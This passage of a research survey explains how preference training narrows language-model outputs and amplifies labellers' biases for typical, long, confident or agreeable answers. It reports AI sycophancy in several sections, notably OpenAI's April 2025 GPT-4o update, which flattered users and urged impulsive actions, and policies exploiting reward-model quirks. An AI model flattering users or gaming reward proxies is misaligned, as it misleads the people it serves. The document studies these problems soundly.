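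Training can also miss rare answers, because it can only reinforce an answer that appears among the samples. If an answer has probability p, the chance that it appears at least once among K samples is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. In a group of 16, an answer with a probability of 5 per cent appears more than half the time, but one with a probability of 0.1 per cent appears in fewer than 2 per cent of groups. An answer that doesn't appear loses probability as the others gain. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves that training with a KL penalty is more likely to reinforce a correct answer the more probable that answer was at the start.

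Theorists disagree about what would happen without this noise. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) finds that GRPO would preserve the ratios among correct answers if there were no noise, and that random drift eliminates correct answers one by one, much as chance can eliminate gene variants in a small population. Sinha and colleagues expect the common answer to become more probable even without noise. The two analyses assume different rules for how a training step changes the probabilities. Neither rule is exact for a real network, because all answers share the same weights.

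Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar also predict that DPO makes the preferred answers more equally likely. Yet Olmo 3 Instruct's answers lost much of their variety in meaning at the DPO stage. Both could be true if the preferred answers resemble one another and DPO makes other answers rarer.

### Where trained models depart from the formula

The test with the numbers 1 and 2 shows that π* alone doesn't explain the results. Both numbers earned the same reward, so π* would have kept their starting ratio, in which 1 was more likely. Most of the collapsed runs ended on 1, but some ended on 2, an outcome that scores worse on the objective. Sampling noise is a plausible cause.

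Kirk and colleagues' summarisation experiment also fits the formula poorly. A stronger KL penalty lowered diversity there, whereas a large enough β should restore all the variety of the reference model. β is also not always constant. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first RLHF work on language models set a target KL divergence and continually adjusted β to stay near it, so the best policy changed during training.

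Most runs also stop long before they reach the optimum, which limits how concentrated the outputs become. With β = 0.001, the formula gives splits so extreme that no run could reach them in a few thousand updates on sampled answers. The formula therefore predicts the direction of change better than its size.

Errors in the reward model matter more as β falls. If two stories are equally good but the reward model mistakenly scores one 0.2 higher, then at β = 0.05 the best policy writes that one 98 per cent of the time. In GX-Chen and colleagues' test on open-ended requests, RLOO scored highest on the reward model used in training, but lower than GRPO and both versions of MARA on a second reward model. Some of the reward a policy gains by giving up variety may therefore come from one reward model's quirks.

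## What labellers' choices reward besides quality

A reward model learns whatever predicts labellers' choices, including things other than quality. When two answers are about equally good, a labeller may pick the one that is longer, sounds more familiar or more confident, or agrees with the user. The reward model learns these preferences too, and training with a small β amplifies them.

### Familiar text

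In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that labellers favour typical text and that this typicality bias is a basic cause of lost variety. They draw on old findings in psychology that people tend to like things more after seeing them often and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

To add this bias to the reward, they need a measure of how typical a text is. They use its log-probability under a base model, which has learned what text usually looks like:

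r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's real quality, ε depends only on the prompt, and α is the strength of the bias. If α is above zero, the more predictable of two equally good answers gets the higher reward.

They estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and correctness rating, they checked whether the more predictable answer had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer that was one standard deviation more predictable than its rival had about a 59 per cent chance of the higher rating.

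They also counted how often the preferred answer was the more probable one in four other datasets. Across five base models, the rate ranged from 51.6 to 61.7 per cent. It was lowest for human comparisons of summaries, at between about 52 and 56 per cent. This evidence is weaker, because the count does not control for correctness and GPT-4 supplied all the labels in one of the datasets.

### From a taste for the typical to a narrower model

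The best policy under the KL penalty multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β). With the biased reward, part of that factor is exp( (α/β) log π_ref ), which is simply π_ref raised to the power α/β. So, with ∝ meaning "proportional to",

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp( r_true(x, y)/β )

The term ε is the same for every answer, so it cancels. Training raises the starting ratio between the probabilities of two equally good answers to the power 1 + α/β instead of preserving it. An exponent above 1 works like a lower temperature and makes common answers even more common.

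The cat names can illustrate this, with invented probabilities. Suppose all five names are equally good, β is 0.1 and useless replies have already disappeared.

| Name | α = 0 (exponent 1) | α = 0.1 (exponent 2) | α = 0.57 (exponent 6.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 37.5% | 54.5% | 92.9% |
| Milo | 25.0% | 24.2% | 6.1% |
| Cleo | 18.8% | 13.6% | 0.9% |
| Felix | 12.5% | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Pepper | 6.3% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

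Luna starts out six times as common as Pepper. With an exponent of 2 it becomes 36 times as common, and with an exponent of 6.7 more than 160,000 times. Zhang and colleagues conclude that even a perfect reward model and perfect optimisation could narrow the output, because the bias is already in the data. As a remedy, they propose a prompt that asks for several answers with their probabilities.

### What the HelpSteer test leaves open

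Two answers with the same correctness rating can still differ in clarity, organisation and style. A clearly written answer is probably both easier to predict and more helpful, so part of the measured α may reflect quality. To isolate labellers' preference for familiar text, the researchers would have to match the answers on these features too.

The size of α is a bigger problem. The HelpSteer fit uses the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum over its tokens. The two are the same for a one-token cat's name. But suppose two answers have 200 tokens each, and the average log-probability per token is 0.1 higher for one than for the other. Their sums then differ by 20. With α at 0.57, the reward gap is 0.057 using the average and 11.4 using the sum. Labellers would choose the more typical answer 51 per cent of the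 time with the first gap, which is all that HelpSteer supports, and practically always with the second.

If both answers have T tokens, a bonus based on the per-token average gives an exponent of 1 + α/(Tβ). For 200 tokens and β = 0.1, that is 1.03 instead of 6.7. The bias then multiplies the odds of the more typical answer over the other by about 1.8. At β = 0.01 it multiplies them by about 300, so a small enough penalty could still narrow the output severely. If the answers differ in length, the bonus no longer raises the reference distribution to a single power.

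The formula also uses the base model both to measure typicality and as the reference model in the KL penalty, but the reference is usually the SFT model, whose probabilities are different. HelpSteer is therefore reasonable evidence that labellers lean towards predictable text, but a developer can't use the values 0.57 and 0.65 to predict how much variety that leaning will remove.

### Length and confident tone

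A preference for long answers is easier to check because anyone can count words. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest length-related bias in the comparisons that Anthropic published in 2022, though length alone could not separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones. Some of this preference may be justified. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often want detail and supporting evidence, which make answers longer, and that users sometimes ask for a long answer.

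Optimisation can push a modest preference to an extreme. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), answers approached the model's maximum generation length during ordinary PPO training. They also did so under one method of combining several reward models, while a more conservative method kept them shorter.

Developers have since tried to remove the preference for length, and some have overcorrected. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school arithmetic. For each problem they prepared a wrong answer, a short correct answer and a long correct answer, which averaged 184, 171 and 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is short or long. The oldest of the five was no better than chance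 with the short correct answer but usually chose the long one. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, had the opposite bias and chose the correct answer less often when it was long.

People can also mistake confidence for correctness. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier research showing that a confident tone raises people's trust even in wrong answers, and that hedging lowers it. Fein and colleagues tested their five reward models for the same tendency by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged. Hedging the correct answer reduced their accuracy in picking it by 22.6 per cent on average.

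This test measured reward models, not people, so it doesn't show how much of the bias came from the labels. Instructions to labellers can also produce the opposite bias, as InstructGPT's excessive hedging suggests.

Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining. They computed the average difference between a reward model's internal states for hedged and unhedged answers, then removed that component before the model computed its final score. Afterwards, the reward models scored unhedged answers higher on questions where they ranked the answers correctly, and hedged answers higher where they ranked them wrongly. The method also reduced the length bias, but it did not work well for agreement with the user, which doesn't correspond to a single direction in the model's internal state.

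Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward. At the strongest penalty, answers averaged 170 tokens, compared with 204 without it. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Scores on a multiple-choice test did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. The model probably dropped hedges because they take up words and earn no reward.

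Lamparth and colleagues also proved that scores on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a correction removes a bias or shifts it to another. To tell the difference, a developer has to optimise against the corrected reward and measure several features of the resulting answers. They surveyed 30 published papers on such corrections, and none reported enough to establish that a bias had been removed rather than shifted.

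### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should correct them. To look for its source, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tested which features of an answer predict the labeller's choice in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. Labellers were also more likely to choose truthful answers, other things being equal, so the two preferences conflict only when the user is wrong.

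Agreeing with the user is often right, for instance when the user has stated a correct fact. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore separated warranted from unwarranted agreement in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used an AI judge, which matched human labels on about 92 per cent of test items, to classify the user's claims and rate how far each answer agreed with them. They applied it to three datasets: HH-RLHF, which contains the Anthropic comparisons; Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from the users of a public website; and Community Alignment, the five-country dataset whose annotators followed their own opinions. The gaps in the table are in percentage points.

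| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer agrees more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agree equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer agrees less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset, and in two of the datasets the preference for agreement was stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. This is evidence against the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because labellers like flattery. In Chatbot Arena, however, voters strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even a dataset full of valid claims may teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward.

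They found two other sources of sycophancy that don't require human labellers: the AI judge and personal information about the user. To test the judge, they selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make it favour sycophantic answers, and wrote grading criteria that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 training steps, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often under the emphasising criteria. With randomly chosen values, inappropriate agreement rose for some and fell for others. Across 14 models, putting a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points.

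### How optimisation amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the conditions under which preference training makes sycophancy worse. They define β the other way round, so the formula below converts their result. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false claim and 0 if it doesn't. Under the best policy, the chance of endorsement changes by

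Cov( A, exp(r/β) ) / Z

The covariance, taken over the reference model's answers, is positive if endorsing answers have a higher average value of exp(r/β) than correcting ones.

Suppose the reference model endorses a false claim 20 per cent of the time, and every endorsing answer has a reward 0.2 higher than every correcting one. Labellers would then prefer the endorsing answer only 55 per cent of the time, but with β = 0.1 the best policy endorses the claim about 65 per cent of the time. If the gap favours correction instead, endorsement falls to about 3 per cent. The same optimisation can therefore reduce sycophancy or increase it, depending on which kind of answer has the slightly higher reward. If the reference model never endorses the claim, the best policy never does either.

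When optimisation is weak, whether endorsement rises or falls depends only on whether endorsing or correcting answers have the higher average reward. These may not be the answers labellers choose more often. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of pair, and labellers choose the endorsing answer 60 per cent of the time in nine of them but only 1 per cent of the time in the tenth, where endorsement is dangerous. They choose endorsement 54 per cent of the time overall. Yet endorsing answers have a slightly lower average reward, because the one-sided choices in the tenth kind imply a very large difference in reward, so weak optimisation would reduce endorsement. Under strong optimisation, a few endorsing answers with very high rewards can increase endorsement instead.

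Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favour answers that endorse a user's mistake. They added a user's mistaken belief to each of a set of factual questions, then instructed a model to write 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it. The endorsing answers received the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. That share is worrying, although the correcting answers scored higher on most prompts. Answers written under such instructions may also differ from those a model would give without them.

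The measured gap predicted how optimisation changed sycophancy. Choosing the answer with the highest reward-model score from a larger set of candidates increased sycophancy on prompts where the gap favoured endorsement and reduced it on the others. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the corresponding SFT model.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of endorsing answers. The smallest correction that stops endorsement from rising above the reference model's level is

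λ = β log( m₁/m₀ )

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over endorsing and correcting answers. If the logarithm is negative, no correction is needed. In the example, λ is exactly the reward gap of 0.2. They did not train a model with this penalty. It depends on a reliable detector of agreement, and a model in training could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

They also suspect that sycophancy is worse when people judge answers to their own prompts, because a person who holds a mistaken belief may reward answers that share it. The high figure for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where voters judge answers to their own questions, fits this idea, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

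### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had found the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem more simply to too much focus on short-term feedback.

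Standard tests did not catch the problem. The model generally did well on OpenAI's automatic evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update based on the user data. The live comparison relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training had used the same kind of ratings, so the comparison was poorly suited to revealing a bias in them.

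The rollout ended on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user data look good.

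This is unusually direct evidence from a deployed product, but it doesn't isolate the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said each of several changes may have contributed. It did not publish a comparison of versions trained with and without the thumbs data. The ratings also came from users during their own conversations, not from paid labellers following guidelines.

### Whether labels express preferences at all

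So far the discussion has assumed that labellers have preferences, even if these partly reflect tone or length. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question that assumption for many of the judgements that matter most to developers. They draw on sixty years of survey research to distinguish three problems:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but responds anyway. In a classic study from 1964, people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers.
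- A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. People choose differently between treatments with "90% survival" and "10% mortality", although the two mean the same.
- Labellers may also read a criterion differently. "Helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than the other, as in many RLHF tasks. They also accept that comparing two concrete answers can be easier than answering an abstract survey question. They have doubts about judgements involving values, harm, political neutrality and emotional support.

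The researchers tested consistency in two datasets. In PRISM, people from many countries scored chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms, annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers looked for pairs of very similar items scored by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 20 per cent of the pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 36 per cent were. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated one request for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

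The researchers then sorted 44 inconsistent cases from PRISM in which the prompt and answer were identical. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as errors such as careless reading, and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These shares describe only the inconsistent cases, and the sorting involved judgement. In PluriHarms, 71 per cent of the ratings on prompts with equivalent meanings were consistent, but that analysis covered only a few pairs of prompts.

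Labellers without a preference may pick the more familiar, longer or more confident answer, and the reward model then learns to favour those traits. Purely random inconsistency would mostly weaken the signal. Suppose 30 per cent of choices are coin tosses and the rest favour one answer 80 per cent of the time. That answer then wins 71 per cent of comparisons, and the fitted reward gap between the two answers shrinks from 1.39 to 0.90.

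In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated harm about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators raised the mean ratings and, for 18.6 per cent of prompts, reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. Demographic traits and political views explained little of who was inconsistent, so a developer couldn't use them to screen such people out in advance.

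The reversals don't prove that the filtered verdicts are more accurate. An annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could produce part of the link between consistency and strictness. Filtering on consistency might then just select stricter people. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether this filtering improves a reward model.

One recommendation is to build checks into label collection. A project can show labellers the same item twice, reword it, swap the order of the answers or ask several questions about one value. Repeating even a small share of the items would give some indication of label quality at modest cost. These checks can't detect labellers who interpret "helpful" differently from one another but apply their own interpretations consistently. Finding those differences takes interviews or statistical comparisons between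 groups.

### Labellers under strain

A labeller's judgements may also change with working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesise that labellers under sustained stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Other researchers and journalists have documented strain among people who moderate violent and abusive material, some of whom may work for the same vendors that supply preference labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that direct evidence about preference labelling is limited.

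Their arithmetic shows why a small effect could matter. If 20 per cent of labels come from people under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, an even split becomes 53 to 47. That corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12. With β = 0.1, training would make the comforting answer about 3.3 times as likely relative to the other. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove the shift, and high agreement between labellers would not reveal it, because they might all be under the same strain. The 20 per cent and 15 points are illustrative and were not measured.

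For a first audit, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose giving 200 prompts to three successive versions of Tülu 3, taken after SFT, DPO and RLVR. The prompts cover trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. The audit would measure features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings and how soon it turns to practical help. It would test only whether these features can be measured reliably and whether they differ between prompts and versions. To link the features to strain on labellers, researchers would need either controlled experiments on labellers or records of each labeller's choices over time and the material they had seen. Companies do not publish such records.

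## How a labeller's social group affects labels and models

Unlike strain at work, which may be temporary, a labeller's age, sex, ethnicity and politics change slowly or not at all. OpenAI's survey of InstructGPT contractors could not show whether such traits affect labels, but other studies have tested this.

Differences in how groups label answers may not affect a tuned model. Preference training uses only comparisons between answers, so if one group rated every answer half a point higher than another group did, a model would learn the same thing from both.

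### Groups that rate the same texts differently

Pei and Jurgens (2023) recruited a sample of 1,484 people that matched the US population by sex, age and race for *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*. In one task, 262 of them rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments from 1 to 5. After adjustment for other traits, Black annotators gave the same comment a rating about 0.29 points higher than White annotators did. People aged 60 to 64 gave ratings about 0.31 points higher than the youngest adults did. Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly.

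White annotators' average ratings also correlated more closely with the comments' original scores (0.66) than Black or Asian annotators' averages did (about 0.4). Pei and Jurgens infer that the original annotators were probably White. But a representative US sample has far more White annotators, so their average for each comment is based on more ratings and is less noisy, which alone would raise the correlation.

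Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, studied both people's ratings of model answers and the models trained on those ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each read five answers to gender-related prompts and rated how far they agreed that each answer was toxic, stereotyped, sensitive, emotionally aware and helpful. This produced 27,375 ratings. One uncensored model with seven billion parameters generated all the answers. To vary them, the researchers sometimes told it to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person.

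According to the paper, men rated answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did. That figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.82, meaning men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 0.82 times women's. If 40 per cent of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 35 per cent of men would. The table converts all the significant results this way, assuming that 40 per cent of the comparison group agree.

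| Group, and comparison group | The answer is… | Odds ratio | Share who would agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, against women | toxic | 0.82 | 35% |
| Men, against women | stereotyped | 0.79 | 35% |
| Conservatives, against liberals | sensitive | 1.28 | 46% |
| Conservatives, against liberals | emotionally aware | 1.27 | 46% |
| Black, against White participants | sensitive | 1.58 | 51% |
| Black, against White participants | emotionally aware | 1.44 | 49% |
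| Aged 51–60, against 18–30 | helpful | 0.59 | 28% |

The researchers tested 70 such differences, so a few could be significant by chance. But all seven in the table had p-values of 0.01 or less, and we would expect fewer than one of those by chance. The age result is the oddest, because neither people in their forties nor those over 60 differed from the youngest group. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five questions.

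### How little a group reveals about one person

Other studies find that social traits poorly predict how a particular person labels. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, analysed the labels of 348 people who had marked English tweets as sexist or not. One annotator called about a tenth of the tweets sexist, and another 93 per cent. The researchers sorted the annotators by labelling behaviour into three clusters, whose members called an average of 22, 44 and 64 per cent of tweets sexist. Cluster membership was not significantly associated with gender, age, ethnicity, education or country. The researchers also cite an earlier study in which demographic traits explained only about 8 per cent of the variance in sexism labels.

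Other studies also suggest that labels depend only weakly on the labeller's social group. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) measured associations between area of residence and labels for social media posts about US elections, and found values between about 0.08 and 0.15 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, location, income, politics and education together explained only a limited part of the variance. *Who and What?* (2026) concludes that much of the variation may come from individuals reacting differently to particular items.

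According to the survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026), group traits influence labels mostly in socially charged tasks such as judging toxicity, and explain differences less consistently in tasks such as rating how similar two words are. *Beyond Consensus* also warns against assuming that an individual will label the way their group does on average.

Group averages can differ noticeably even when group membership explains only a small share of the variance in ratings. Suppose two equally large groups have the same spread of ratings, and group membership explains 8 per cent of the total variance. Their averages are then about 0.6 standard deviations apart. If one person is drawn at random from each group, the one from the stricter group will be the stricter of the two only about 66 per cent of the time. Group membership is therefore a poor predictor of an individual's labels, but replacing one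 group with the other would still shift the average.

### Models tuned on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues tested whether differences between groups' ratings affect the trained model. They used DPO to tune seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. For each comparison, they trained one copy of a model on one group's ratings and another copy on an equal number of ratings from the other group. GPT-4o mini then scored the models' answers.

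Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than models tuned on conservatives' ratings. Those tuned on White participants' ratings scored 4.7 points higher than those tuned on Black participants' ratings. Models tuned on women's ratings scored 3.4 points lower for toxicity than those tuned on men's. The differences appeared only on the dimension used in training. For example, models tuned on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness.

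Conservative and Black participants had rated answers as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did, yet the models tuned on their ratings scored lower when GPT-4o mini judged them. The liberal and White participants may have been stricter, so that the answers they approved of met a higher standard. GPT-4o mini's judgements of emotional awareness may also be closer to theirs. Those judgements matched those of two human experts on 85 per cent of a sample of 50 answers, but the participants did not rate the tuned models. The scores therefore show that the models differ but do not establish that one group's labels are better.

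The evidence for these differences has other weaknesses. Each person rated only five answers, which is too few to distinguish a lasting preference from a passing reaction. Agreement within groups was low, between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 138 Black participants, the comparison by ethnicity used at most 690 ratings from each group. All seven models were trained on ratings from the same people, so the consistent results across models don't show that other members of these groups would produce the same differences. The researchers did not compare models tuned on random subsets of participants, which would have shown how large a gap can arise by chance.

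Some technical choices mattered more than whose ratings the models learned from. Training on the original five-point toxicity ratings reduced the toxicity score by 0.242, against 0.225 for a three-point version and 0.198 for a yes-or-no version. The yes-or-no version left out neutral ratings, so it also had less data. The researchers then compared ways of handling disagreement:

| Ratings used in training | Fall in toxicity score |
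|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| The average, rounded to the nearest rating | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| One person's rating | 0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, because keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than majority voting. But the datasets probably differed in size. With 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 answers, keeping every rating could supply about three times as much data as keeping one per answer. Participants were unanimous on only about 15 per cent of answers, which may be why keeping only unanimous answers did so badly.

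Size can't be the whole explanation, because averaging also leaves one rating per answer and did nearly as well as keeping them all. Averaging also hides disagreement, so this result doesn't show that a model needs to see it. Majority voting may have done poorly because an answer had only about three raters choosing among five ratings. Often no rating would have had a majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. That would also explain why voting was barely better than using one person's rating.

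Tuning can also exaggerate differences between labellers. Mohammadi and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-4.1 mini for each of their three clusters of annotators. After SFT, which included some examples shared across clusters, the copy for the most lenient cluster classified 21 per cent of tweets as sexist and the copy for the strictest classified 65 per cent, almost exactly matching their annotators. Further training with DPO changed these rates to 1.5 and 95 per cent. The DPO pairs came only from tweets on which the clusters disagreed, so each copy learned only what set its cluster apart. Adding pairs on which everyone agreed removed the exaggeration.

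### Whose opinions models match

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues introduced OpinionQA, a test built from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. It compares the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers with the shares of a social group that chose each one. Where the answers have a natural order, the match on one question is

match = 1 − W/(N − 1)

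N is the number of options, and W is the average number of steps probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If a model gives four options 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent and a group gives them 40, 30, 20 and 10, W is 1 and the match is 0.67.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) applied this measure to seven open reward models. Elle had each model score every possible answer to a question, then turned the scores into probabilities with the formula language models use for tokens at a temperature of 1. How well the reward models matched people overall varied mainly by model. On questions from PRISM, the dataset of people's ratings of chatbots, the match with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93.

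The models were more consistent in which groups they matched best and worst. When groups were ranked by how well each model matched them on OpinionQA, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67. The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best, and some religious groups and people at the political extremes less well. Telling a reward model to answer as a member of a group barely changed its scores, and most models matched the group better without that instruction. The tests mostly date from 2024, so they don't cover newer reward models.

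This ranking may partly reflect how much the members of each group disagree. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) point out in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* that a prediction spread across the options tends to match a group with divided opinions better, even if the model doesn't share that group's views. If a reward model's scores for the options differ only slightly, its probabilities are nearly equal, so it will seem to match divided groups better than groups whose members mostly agree, such as people at the political extremes.

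Their own study had 23 open language models rate how offensive, polite or intimate texts were. All the models' ratings matched those of White and college-educated annotators best. On average, the match with White annotators was 0.089 higher than with Black annotators for base models and 0.047 higher for tuned models. These gaps shrank further when the researchers adjusted for the number of annotators in each group. Preference labels are probably not the main source of the gap, because it was larger in the base models, which had not yet been trained on labellers' comparisons.

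When Occhipinti and colleagues told the models which group to represent, base models' ratings moved closer to every group's, but tuned models' ratings moved away from those of Black annotators, especially on offensiveness. Black annotators rated comments 0.05 above the overall average on a scale from 0 to 1, but the instruction to represent them raised the tuned models' ratings by 0.08. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet telling a tuned model to answer as a woman raised its ratings by 0.04. The instruction seems to bring out a stereotype of the group.

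### Values that do not come from the labellers

A reward model keeps some of the leanings of the language model it started from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten reward models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual goals and achievement. The pretrained models' word probabilities differed in the same way, and the difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models from both families on identical comparisons. One-word answers are a narrow test, but the result shows that developers who use the same labellers can still get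 reward models with different values if they start from different language models.

A reward model's political leaning may also have several sources. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) found that all the open reward models it tested scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones. The researchers then trained reward models only to recognise truthful statements, using data without explicitly political content. In 11 of 12 cases, these models still scored left-leaning statements higher. An auditor therefore can't infer the labellers' politics from a reward model's political leaning.

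Most studies of finished language models also find that the models lean left, according to the review in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025). One re-examination found a smaller effect, and other work found that models lean left on some topics and right on others.

### Attempts to broaden the pool

PRISM balanced its participants by demographic group and focused on conversations about values. Participants judged answers from 21 models. Yet *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, found that a varied pool of people was not enough.

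Before collecting that dataset, the researchers surveyed nationally representative samples, about 15,000 people in total, from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips. For most prompts, the researchers wrote or edited two answers to express opposing values and one to be balanced, and the fourth was a Llama model's usual answer. The values came from two dimensions that political scientists use to compare countries, one running from traditional to secular and the other from concern with security to concern with self-expression.

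People's answers varied widely in every country, though their average was near the balanced answer. In English, all 21 models tested gave almost exclusively secular, self-expressive answers. The models' range covered only 41 per cent of people's scores. In French, Italian and Portuguese, the models leaned less strongly this way, and in Hindi some gave more traditional answers.

The 41 per cent figure probably overstates the mismatch somewhat. If the prompts were split evenly between the two dimensions, each person's score on a dimension came from only about seven choices, whereas a model's score used every prompt. Someone with no real leaning could easily score far from the centre by chance. The answers people chose from also included clearly opposed ones, and someone who picked a traditional answer might still be content with a balanced one. Neither problem explains why all the models leaned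 the same way.

This uniformity limits what labellers can teach a model. Out of four answers sampled from one model, at least one expressed traditional values only 15 per cent of the time on average, and security values 30 per cent of the time. If all four answers are secular, a religious labeller's choice among them doesn't record what that person would have preferred. Prompting, SFT, DPO and GRPO all worked poorly when the researchers used PRISM's prompts and original answers to teach a model each of the four values. All four methods worked much better once the researchers replaced the original answers with a deliberately varied set.

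## How disagreeing labellers are reduced to one reward

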